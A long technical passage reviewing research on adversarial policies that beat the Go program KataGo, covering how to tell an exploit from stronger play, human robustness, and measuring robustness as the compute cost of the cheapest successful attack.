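- The attack's cost in absolute units as well as a percentage, with the calculation behind the victim's cost.
- The win rate, the victim's search budget and the training cost for the same version of the adversary, preferably at several points during training.
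- The cost of the final stage and of any warm start, and whether other attackers could obtain the starting network.
- Any training that appears in both the attacker's and the victim's bill.
- The compute actually spent, next to any estimate of what an efficient run would have cost.
- A rough total for failed runs, tuning and training past the chosen version.
- The compute the attacker uses per game, and how well a simple untrained attack does against the same victim.

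## Telling an exploit from stronger play

A program can beat a strong opponent with little compute and without exploiting any particular weakness. KataGo overtook two earlier programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after 513 GPU-days because its training method was far more efficient. Judged by win rate and compute alone, KataGo would count as a very successful attack on both, although it was just a better player. Reporting compute therefore doesn't rule out that a win came from a better training method, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call a player trained that way an attack.

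Tseng and colleagues report a case in which an ordinary player did better than an adversary. The 2022 KataGo network won 66% of its games against the final victim of their nine rounds of attack and defence, while the adversary trained to beat that victim won 59%, with both sides using 4,096 visits. The 2022 network had never played this victim and presumably won because the defensive training had weakened the victim's ordinary play. The two opponents do differ in compute, since the 2022 network used 77% as much as the victim's total and the adversary used 26%. But we can't tell from those figures how either opponent won.

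### The non-transitivity test

Wang and colleagues therefore look for a cycle involving a third player, the baseline. The adversary beats the victim, the victim beats the baseline, and the baseline beats the adversary. With β for the baseline and u for the first player's average score, as before, the conditions are

u(α, ν) > 1/2, u(ν, β) > 1/2, u(β, α) > 1/2

Elo ratings assume that a single number measures each player's strength and that the stronger player always has the better chance, which would rule out such a cycle. Under that assumption, the cyclic adversary's 97.3% win rate against the 2022 victim at 4,096 visits would put it 400 × log₁₀(0.973/0.027) ≈ 620 points above a program that is already much stronger than any human. If a weak human can beat the adversary, its success against KataGo must come from something other than general strength.

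The baseline should be much weaker than the victim. Players of similar strength often form cycles because each player's style works better against some opponents than others, so a cycle among three professionals would be unremarkable.

The project page *Human games* lists four games played by Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice. He beat the cyclic adversary by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, and the pass adversary by 314.5 and 253.5. A full-sized board has 361 points, so the pass adversary was left with very little. KataGo beats top professionals, so it would also beat a novice.

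The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month. It played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. KGS ranks rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan, so 17 kyu is a novice rank. JBXKata005, the KataGo bot that a human expert beat with the same strategy, held a rank of 9 dan. The public games are better evidence of the adversary's strength than four games by one person, although some opponents were bots, and wins against them could have raised its rank.

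In all these games, the adversary's search modeled its human opponents as the 2022 KataGo network with one visit. Its plans may therefore have relied on mistakes that KataGo makes and people don't, which would make it look worse at Go than it is. Wang and colleagues conjecture that an accurate model of its opponents would not have helped much, because the attack transfers poorly even between KataGo networks, but this evidence is indirect and they did not test the conjecture. A simple check would be to have the adversary play people directly from its policy network, which requires no predictions about the opponent.

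Its games against KataGo, where the prediction problem is much smaller, also suggest that it is a weak player. In the game that the team's expert analyzed in detail, the adversary played poor moves from the start. KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, and the expert agreed that a strong human would have had a large advantage. The adversary also beat the 2022 victim, using 8,192 visits, only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the same sizes on which it built rings. About 11% of its training games used smaller boards, so a generally stronger player should have won there too.

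The adversary's results against old KataGo networks don't fit a single scale of strength either. As it learned to beat the later networks in its curriculum, its win rate against the weak first network fell. A player that was simply getting stronger would have improved against both.

### Does Go become more transitive with skill?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gave some reason to expect that nobody would find such a cycle at the highest levels of play. It proposed that the strategies of many games form a shape like a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is how many strategies beat one another in cycles at that strength. The shape is wide in the middle and narrows towards perfect play, where skill matters more than style. It also narrows towards the bottom, among players who are trying to lose.

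"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has the wide part of the top, where strategies beat one another in cycles. It shows that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. The proof relies on players being able to send each other information through their moves before the result is settled. Each strategy signals its identity with its early moves, and the two then play out the result that a prearranged table assigns to them. These strategies are very weak because they follow the table rather than play to win.

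The narrowing towards perfect play is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues support with data from nine games. Large collections of human games show the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used a billion games and found the most cycles at middle ratings, with fewer as ratings rose. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar peak in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

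Wang and colleagues present their result as a contrast to this picture. In the formal version of the hypothesis, Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into layers such that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Cycles can then occur only within a layer. KataGo, the novice and the adversary form a cycle, so they must all belong to the same layer. So must anyone else who loses to KataGo and beats the adversary, which includes most amateurs and all professionals. This layer stretches from novices to a superhuman program, so it is far wider than the narrow tip the hypothesis predicts for the strongest play.

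The Go result undermines the inference that KataGo is safe against weak players because it is so strong, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts few cycles near perfect play, and KataGo may still be far from perfect, even though it is far better than people. The chess and xiangqi data also come from people playing ordinary opponents, not from players who had trained for millions of games to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that an algorithm told to beat a given agent may find a very weak strategy that does so. They cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and expect cycles to cause more trouble for training algorithms than for people.

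### The dispute over the pass attack

Many Go players rejected the pass attack when it was the only attack Wang and colleagues had published. The main arguments appear in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Critics objected that KataGo wins the sample games under human rules. They also pointed out that its developers built it mainly for people, who would be annoyed if it insisted on capturing every dead stone. In the critics' view, the attackers had won on a technicality of computer scoring.

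Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and that its human-style options were off. One of these options, friendlyPassOk, encourages KataGo to pass when a game seems to be over. Most of the test games used a KataGo command that doesn't support such options.

One critic argued that the training rules differed crucially because they don't require a player to capture stones inside provably safe territory. The critic withdrew the claim after checking how the rules define such territory. The stones around KataGo's large area were not provably safe, so the training rules would also have scored the game as a loss for KataGo.

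KataGo's own predictions support the researchers. Playing without search, the 2022 victim passed and lost in 247 of 250 games against the pass adversary. After its last move before the end, it always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, but it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points. The value network is trained to predict results under the rules in force, so this is a mistake and not politeness towards human opponents. A neural network can judge the position accurately. The adversary's much smaller network predicted a 98.6% chance of winning for its own side, and the true figure was 98.8%.

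Even granting all of this, one commenter argued that KataGo's network works like intuition and that search exists to catch what intuition misses. In the commenter's view, positions where passing loses are too rare in training for the network to learn them, and training it to recognize them might make it weaker elsewhere. One of the researchers answered that the network learns to imitate KataGo's search, so it had in effect been trained to avoid the losing pass. The commenter replied that this works only if the relevant positions come up often enough. Both can be right, because the network makes a real error under its own rules, but someone who uses KataGo with a normal amount of search has little reason to care.

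The novice also played under the disputed rules. His wins against the pass adversary took 428 and 473 moves, presumably because he captured the stray stones before passing. Someone who knows how the scoring works can therefore beat this adversary easily, and the non-transitivity test succeeds without relying on human scoring.

The cyclic attack works under any rules, so KataGo's losses to it do not depend on scoring. More search does not always prevent them either. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, went back to the last position in each from which it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. These positions are harder than average because they came from games KataGo had already lost, but no practical search budget comes close to a billion visits.

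The cyclic attack leaves open whether the premature pass was a flaw worth fixing in a program made for people. It also doesn't show that all of KataGo's errors survive search, and the error behind the pass attack clearly does not. Some commenters thought it unsurprising in theory that someone could exploit a program trained by self-play, but they were surprised by how severe the errors were in such a strong program.

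### Mistakes that a human would not make

The non-transitivity test examines the adversary's strength, while Tseng and colleagues examine the victim's play, using a standard they call human robustness. Suppose an observer who knows everything about a game can stop it at any point and ask a person of ordinary skill to make some of the program's decisions. The program is human-robust if the observer can find no point where that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result than the program.

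Each condition excludes something:

- The observer chooses when to intervene, so the person doesn't have to notice the danger in advance or play better than KataGo for a whole game.
- "Ordinary skill" comes from patent law and means normal competence in the field. A stricter or looser version could use professionals or complete beginners.
- "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses.
- "Intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. Beginners often capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but may happen to spoil an attack. They would lose this protection as they improved.
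- In Go, a "substantially better" result means a win instead of a loss. A stricter standard could also count a gain of more than five points.

The definition also applies only to a specified set of opponents. Without this limit, no program could pass, because the opponents would include a hypothetical all-powerful one that beats every program but resigns as soon as it detects a human. For Go, Tseng and colleagues consider opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of compute and grey-box access.

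In the game that the team's expert analyzed, KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits. By move 189 it is far ahead, but White has almost finished surrounding a ring of Black stones in the upper left. One move would save the ring and keep the lead. KataGo plays elsewhere, loses the ring and goes on for another 109 moves with no chance of recovering. If the observer stopped the game just before this mistake and handed the move to an amateur, even a near-beginner might see how to save the ring, as the expert noted. The amateur would be making the move on purpose, to save a large group in danger, and it would turn a loss into a win by a huge margin, so KataGo fails the test.

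Tseng and colleagues judge that amateurs could defend against their later attacks virtually every time. In the ring attacks, the defender can capture the small group inside the ring, which has few empty points next to it and no way to escape. In the gift attack, the defender only has to keep the two stones. They support this judgment by describing the defence in each position. A trial with amateurs would be stronger evidence. It should include some ordinary positions, because being asked to take over is a hint that something important is happening.

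Human robustness separates an exploit from stronger play because, if a program beat KataGo through better judgment, an amateur could not step in at any point and reliably turn the game around. The standard would miss an adversary that led KataGo into errors too subtle for any human to correct, but the non-transitivity test would catch it if it played badly against everyone else.

### When the adversary can hurt itself

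In Go, the attacker knows what counts as success, because every win for the adversary is a loss for the victim. Success is less clear in games where the players share some interests. If two robots have to cook a meal together, an adversary can ruin its partner's score by not cooking. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. An agent sabotages itself when it acts against its own interests in the game because its training objective rewards it for doing so.

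A small game modelled on their example shows the problem. Both players receive the number in the table.

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that only minimizes the victim's reward always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so the attack reveals no weakness for it to fix. Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational, which means its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner policy. E is never a best response, but D is a best response to B. A rational adversary therefore plays D against a victim that always plays A, and the victim gets 0. The victim can fix this weakness by playing A and B half the time each, which averages 0.5 against any rational partner.

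The requirement changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because minimizing the victim's reward is the same as maximizing one's own. The most damaging adversary is therefore a best response to the victim. The cyclic adversary's moves look terrible to a Go player, but they are not self-sabotage, because they help it beat KataGo.

To train rational adversaries, Lauffer and colleagues add a second agent, the manipulator. The adversary trains only to do well with the manipulator as its partner. The manipulator adjusts its play so that what the adversary learns will work badly with the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the adversary with the victim.

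In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the victim scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 when paired with a rational adversary. The victim's learned policy depended on the two cooks passing each other clockwise. The adversary went counterclockwise, so they blocked each other, but going counterclockwise is sensible with a partner who does the same.

In a second game, the players earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour. An ordinary adversary brought all seven victims down to zero by collecting no coins, so robust victims scored the same as fragile ones. A victim trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 with the basic rational adversary, but only 0.16 with a variant. The variant looks for behaviour that makes the victim do badly while another trained agent does well. That other agent serves much the same purpose as the novice in Go, because its success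 shows that the victim could have done better against the same adversary.

Rationality is still a weaker condition than it sounds, because the adversary only has to play well with some possible partner, and the victim may never meet that partner. For example, if every cook the victim will meet in a kitchen goes clockwise, its failure with one who doesn't may be harmless.

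## Robustness as the cost of the cheapest successful attack

Almost any fixed Go program has some opponent that can beat it, so exploitability does little to distinguish fragile programs from robust ones. The compute needed to train such an opponent distinguishes them better, and Tseng and colleagues turn it into a measure called training-compute robustness.

### The definition

Take a victim ν that uses a fixed amount of compute I(ν) on each move. A training scheme t is a recipe for an attack, such as an algorithm with particular settings. It takes C(t) of compute and produces an adversary α_t. The victim's robustness at level p is

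R_p(ν) = min C(t), over all t in 𝒯 with u(α_t, ν) ≥ 1 − p and I(α_t) ≤ I(ν)

𝒯 is the set of schemes under consideration, and p is the share of games that the victim may still win. An adversary that wins 91% of its games is therefore evidence about R_p at p = 9%. As p falls, the attacker must win more often, so R_p rises or stays the same. Dividing R_p by the victim's own training compute gives the relative version, which has no units.

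The limit on compute per move excludes adversaries that win just by looking further ahead than the victim. It also makes robustness a property of a network and its search budget together. The same weights count as two different victims when they play with 512 visits and with 4,096, and one may be much harder to attack than the other.

The definition doesn't require the adversary to exploit anything. Tseng and colleagues point out that any self-play algorithm gives an upper bound on R_p if it eventually produces a player that beats the victim often enough. In their own training runs, a 10-block convolutional network trained for 121 GPU-days ended up slightly stronger than an 8-layer transformer trained for about 300. Ordinary training thus puts the transformer's relative robustness at the 50% level at no more than about 40%, even though nobody had looked for a weakness. A low R_p therefore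 can't replace the non-transitivity test.

### Bounds that need no attack

A player scores half the points on average against a copy of itself, so u(ν, ν) = 1/2. An attacker can therefore reach the 50% level by playing a copy of the victim. With white-box access, the attacker can copy the weights without any training, so R_0.5 is zero for every program. Without the weights, the attacker can repeat the victim's training run, so R_0.5 is at most the victim's own training compute.

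Tseng and colleagues give the zero only for white-box attackers, but the way their adversaries play suggests that it also applies to many grey-box attackers. Those adversaries query the victim's network during the match as well as in training. An attacker with the same access could run KataGo's public search code, send each position in the search to the victim's network, and play the move the search selects. It would play just as the victim does, with the same compute per move and no training. This requires the value network's estimates, which the threat model of Wang and colleagues allows. Tseng and colleagues mention only the policy network, and with move probabilities alone the attacker could copy only a victim that doesn't search.

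An attacker that can query the victim only before the match would have to train a copy of it. By a rough calculation that neither paper makes, this should take far less compute than repeating the victim's training. In KataGo's public run, each stored position took one full search of 1,500 visits and, on average, about three quick searches of 250, or some 2,250 evaluations. A query gives move probabilities and a winning estimate for a position with one evaluation. The attacker still has to train the copy on these answers, but that may not take much compute. In the work on transformers, 22 GPU-days of training on games that smaller networks had already played made a 16-layer transformer 286 Elo points stronger than the 8-layer one. The self-play that followed took several times as much compute and added 18 points.

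A copy made this way would probably be slightly weaker than the original. If it were 20 Elo points weaker, it would score about 47%, just below the 50% level. That gap is a poor basis for measuring robustness because it is only a small obstacle for an attacker. Results at the 50% level mostly reflect the attacker's access, so comparisons between victims should use win rates well above 50%.

The amount of search the adversary uses also matters. The retrained cyclic adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network, which is no better than a copy of that network would do with equal search. But the adversary needed only about 300 evaluations by the victim's network per move, while the victim used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also tested a copy of the victim with a fixed search budget, and found that their strongest adversaries hold up better than the copy as the victim's budget grows.

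### Which published attacks count

The pass adversary exceeds the limit on compute per move. Wang and colleagues report that it beat the 2022 victim in 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the victim's compute. But it used 600 visits per move against a victim without search, and about half of those visits ran the victim's own network. The adversary therefore used about 300 times as much compute per move as the victim, so 0.13% isn't a bound on R_p as defined. The cyclic adversary won 1,048 straight games against a victim without search, but for the same reason that result can't be used to bound R_p either.

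An adversary with 600 visits attacking a victim with 512 exceeds the limit if we count visits, but not if we count arithmetic, because half of its visits run only its own small network. However, these attacks don't depend on searching more deeply than the victim. When Tseng and colleagues reduced the adversaries' search, three adversaries, including the gift adversary, still won between 55% and 91% of their games with 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% with no search.

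The adversaries are well within the limit against victims that search more. The table gives some of the published results as upper bounds, which count all training since the original random weights.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Level p | Upper bound on R_p, in V100 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 victim with the passing ban | 4,096 | 64.6% | 35% | 750 |
| 2022 victim with the passing ban | 4,096 | 94% | 6% | 1,206 |
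| 2022 victim | 10 million | 72% | 28% | 2,223 |
| December 2023 network | 512 | 91% | 9% | 1,861 |
| May 2024 network | 4,096 | 75% | 25% | 3,671 |
| May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% | 44% | 3,671 |

Further attacks can only lower these numbers. A successful attack proves that one scheme works with a given amount of compute, but proving that no scheme works with less would require trying every scheme in 𝒯. For example, the continuous adversary set a bound of 4,476 GPU-days for the December 2023 network, with a 27% win rate at 65,536 visits. The big adversary lowered the bound to 3,671 GPU-days with a 35% win rate, although it had trained against a different network.

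### Why a failed attack proves little

The attacker's win rate doesn't rise smoothly with compute, so we can't extend the curve to estimate how much compute a stronger attack would take. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. In the seventh of the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues had planned to stop the adversary's training after 200 million steps, but its win rate began to climb faster at 190 million, so they let it continue to 372 million. With a slightly smaller budget, they would have recorded a much weaker attack.

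Other runs level off and may never recover. Both adversaries that attacked the final victim of the nine rounds without training against its intermediate versions leveled off. The atari adversary, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, started from the early cyclic adversary. It improved steadily until late in its training, when its win rate against the victim at 4,096 visits stalled at 4%. The stalling adversary, named for opening with a pass, reached 5%. Tseng and colleagues say that, judging by the atari adversary's training curve, its win rate might have stayed flat forever or shot up as the original adversary's did. They cannot say how much more compute it would need to win even 10% of games at 65,536 visits.

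The victim was beatable with deep search, because the ninth-round adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. If the researchers had trained only the atari and stalling adversaries, they might well have concluded that the defence worked at 4,096 visits and above.

An adversary's success against moderate search is a poor guide to its success against deep search. Tseng and colleagues compare six adversaries that never trained against more than about a thousand visits. The ninth-round, continuous and big adversaries still did well against much deeper search, but the gift, atari and stalling adversaries didn't. The stalling adversary had won 91% of games at 512 visits, whereas the ninth-round adversary trained only up to 512 visits and still did well at 65,536.

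The three adversaries that carried over had each used more total compute (3,671 to 7,337 GPU-days, including their starting networks) than any of the others (1,401 to 2,434). But those three also began from networks that already beat a strong victim with deep search, which may have steered them away from fragile tricks. The stalling adversary began from such a network too, and it still failed. Six runs that differ in victim, starting point and curriculum are not enough to separate these explanations from luck.

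Some attacks may fail against deep search no matter how long the adversary trains. Pelrine, the researchers' Go expert, reproduced the gift attack by hand against a victim with one visit but failed at 256 and 512. He and his colleagues suggest that the attack works only if the victim rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search the few moves further that would reveal the disaster. More search makes this balance harder to strike, because the disaster always comes after the same small number of moves. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so the attacker can push the danger beyond the victim's search horizon. If this explanation is right, more training would help the gift adversary less than one that attacks rings.

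### Searching over many attackers

Each of the Go attacks is essentially one training run, with settings that the researchers adjusted along the way. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran a much larger search in a different field. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, they trained policies to control simulated robots and attacked them by slightly altering their sensor readings. In the main comparison, an attacker learns which harmful action the robot should take, then uses the victim's gradients to find a small change in the readings that triggers that action. They ran this attack with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences.

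For each defence, they took the most damaging 5% of the combinations of attack settings, about 22. They measured the overlap between two defences by dividing the number of shared combinations by the number in either group. The overlap was low, and settings that broke one defence were often useless against another. A defence can therefore look robust because the attacker used settings that work better against a different one. Earlier studies had typically tried between 30 and about 200 combinations.

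The choice of attack can also change which defence looks best. In a walking task, the PA-ATLA defence never earned less than 4,701 points under one family of attacks, while Andam and colleagues' method dropped to 2,155. Under another family, PA-ATLA dropped to 1,624, while their method stayed above 3,000. Their method therefore ranks higher when each defence is judged by its worst score over all attacks. The scores varied a lot between runs, and the researchers have an interest in their own method, but the general point doesn't depend on which defence won. The researchers also show that an average over attackers can favour a policy that fails catastrophically against a few of them. R_p avoids this error because it depends only on the cheapest successful attack.

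This evidence bears on Go only by analogy, because the attacker changes a robot's sensor readings rather than placing stones, and needs white-box access to compute the gradients. The warning about tuning still applies, since the Go attacks also learn by trial and error and have many settings. A comparable search in Go is impractical. The atari adversary's final stage took 1,237 GPU-days, so 432 such runs would take about 530,000, or roughly 25 times the compute used to train the 2022 victim. R_p would count only the successful run that used the least compute, but finding that run would require compute for the others too.

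In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, Rubin (2026) studied an attack closer to those on KataGo. Legends of Code and Magic is a two-player card game with hidden hands, and its champion program, ByteRL, plays directly from its network. Rubin built an opponent that samples possible hidden cards and searches over its own plans for the turn. One version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two look evenly matched.

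Rubin then froze each program and trained an attacker against it for 250 rounds of reinforcement learning. The attacker trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of its games, while the one trained against a searching program that sampled 16 possible worlds won only 61.9%. Two programs that are equal in ordinary play can apparently differ by 28 percentage points in how often they lose to an opponent trained to beat them.

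The comparison is imperfect because the searching program's settings differed between the two matches. In the even match, it sampled 64 worlds and knew nothing about the opponent's deck. Against the attacker, it sampled 16 but knew which cards were in the deck. That knowledge raises the program's win rate against ByteRL from 50.5% to 59.6%, so some of the 28 points may come from ordinary strength. Rubin also ran each attack only once. A version with 64 worlds did worse than the one with 16, losing 69.3% of its games, which suggests that results could shift by several points from run to run. Still, a gap of 28 points is probably too large to be chance alone.

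The attacker reached a 90% win rate against ByteRL within 50 rounds of training, so 50 rounds is an upper bound on R_p at the 10% level. Against the searching programs it never exceeded 75%, so the amount of training needed for a 90% win rate is unknown. Equal numbers of rounds also don't mean equal compute, because games against a searching program take longer to generate.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

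Tseng and colleagues tried to make KataGo harder to attack by training it repeatedly against new adversaries. They began with the 2022 victim and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim trained until its win rate against a frozen copy of the latest adversary levelled off. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it again.

Only 18% of the victim's training games were against the adversary. The rest were self-play, which helps preserve ordinary strength. Each self-play game yields twice as many training positions as a game against the adversary, so the adversary's games made up about 10% of the data. Preliminary tests had shown that a larger share could weaken the victim's ordinary play, while a much smaller one slowed its training to defend against the adversary.

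| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Deepest victim search in attack training, visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The defence took very little compute, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much over the nine rounds. Within each round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played badly and never changed. The victim also retained what it had learned in earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games from all of them.

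The eighth-round victim was less secure than the last column of the table might suggest. Its own adversary trained for 308 GPU-days and progressed only as far as 16 visits, but the ninth-round adversary beat every earlier victim at 4,096 visits, including those from rounds five and six, whose own adversaries had also done poorly. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. Attacks on the victims from rounds five, six and eight may still take longer to find, which would count as robustness in the sense of R_p.

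All nine adversaries attacked rings but built them differently. One placed a very large group inside the ring, and others claimed their own territory and let the victim cut off part of it. The ninth ended up with a small diamond of stones enclosed by a square. A human can defend against all of them the same way, but the victim seems to have learned each variant more or less separately.

The atari adversary found another variant without training against any of the intermediate victims. It leads the victim to build a ring that contains several bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones facing each other across a gap. A bamboo joint is normally strong because a player who loses one link can make the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to cut a joint. When the victim connects, it fills the ring's last empty neighbouring point, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim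 could have saved the ring by making any of several captures elsewhere.

The increase in compute needed for a successful attack depends on how much the victim searches. At 256 visits, the atari adversary won over 60% of its games after only 500 GPU-days, so attacking the victim at that level hadn't become much harder, if at all. It later won 81% at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits, the original cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the 2022 victim after 750 GPU-days, while the atari adversary won 4% against the final victim after 1,401. Of the known attacks that win more than half their games against the final victim at that setting, the ninth-round adversary used the least compute, winning 59% after 7,337 GPU-days.

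That is a tenfold increase in the best known bound. The compute an attack actually needs may have risen much less, because only two new attacks were tried on the final victim, and although both stalled, others might not. The ninth-round adversary also trained against eight private versions of the victim, which an outsider wouldn't have.

The defender also used 4,392 GPU-days on this protection, 282 for the victim and the rest for the first eight adversaries. That is about a fifth of the 2022 victim's training compute. The victim lost an estimated 107 Elo points of ordinary strength at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that generating attacks is the bottleneck and that the defence might succeed if varied attacks took less compute to generate. Wang and colleagues had made a similar suggestion about the ring positions in KataGo's official training. Their retrained adversary needed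 more compute per percentage point of win rate than the original, so they thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take too much compute. The big adversary's later success after only 293 GPU-days of further training is evidence against extrapolating that trend.

### Changing the type of network

Tseng and colleagues tested whether the ring weakness comes from the victim's design by replacing the main body of KataGo's network with a 16-layer vision transformer and training it from scratch on games against itself. KataGo's convolutional layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, which might explain why it misjudges rings, whereas a transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer.

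The resulting program was weaker than KataGo but still very strong. With 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was 3,863, just below the human record of 3,877. A version with 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening that had also troubled early versions of KataGo.

With 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of its games to the retrained cyclic adversary. The researchers also found a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning, but the transformer with 512 visits gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%.

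Tseng and colleagues argue that if sixteen layers are too few for the transformer to reason about the whole board, it should do better on small boards. Their adversary still beat it at 13 by 13, while the 2022 victim had been vulnerable down to 12 by 12. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe.

The transformer became vulnerable to both adversaries early in training, and this vulnerability showed no sign of shrinking as its play improved. A convolutional network trained for comparison followed the same pattern, but became vulnerable at a lower level of play. Transformers may therefore be slightly more robust at a given strength.

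The attack took 467% of the transformer's training compute, but that figure is high mainly because the transformer had so little training. Training an equally strong opponent would take only about 100%, so at the 50% level the attack is worse than the trivial bound. In absolute terms, an attacker who already had the cyclic adversary needed 409 GPU-days, not much more than the 293 that the big adversary's final stage took. Measuring robustness relative to training compute can make a lightly trained program look safer than KataGo, so comparisons between victims need the absolute figures too.

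A person can also carry out the attack without training an adversary. Pelrine beat the transformer playing at 65,536 visits and found that attack the easiest of the later ones to reproduce. On his third attempt at imitating the big adversary, he beat the December 2023 network playing at 4,096 visits. R_p covers only trained policies, so these games don't bound it, and Pelrine had studied games from adversaries that took thousands of GPU-days to train. But he needed only the plan, not the adversary's network. If someone could write that plan into a program, the attack might take far less compute than any in the table.
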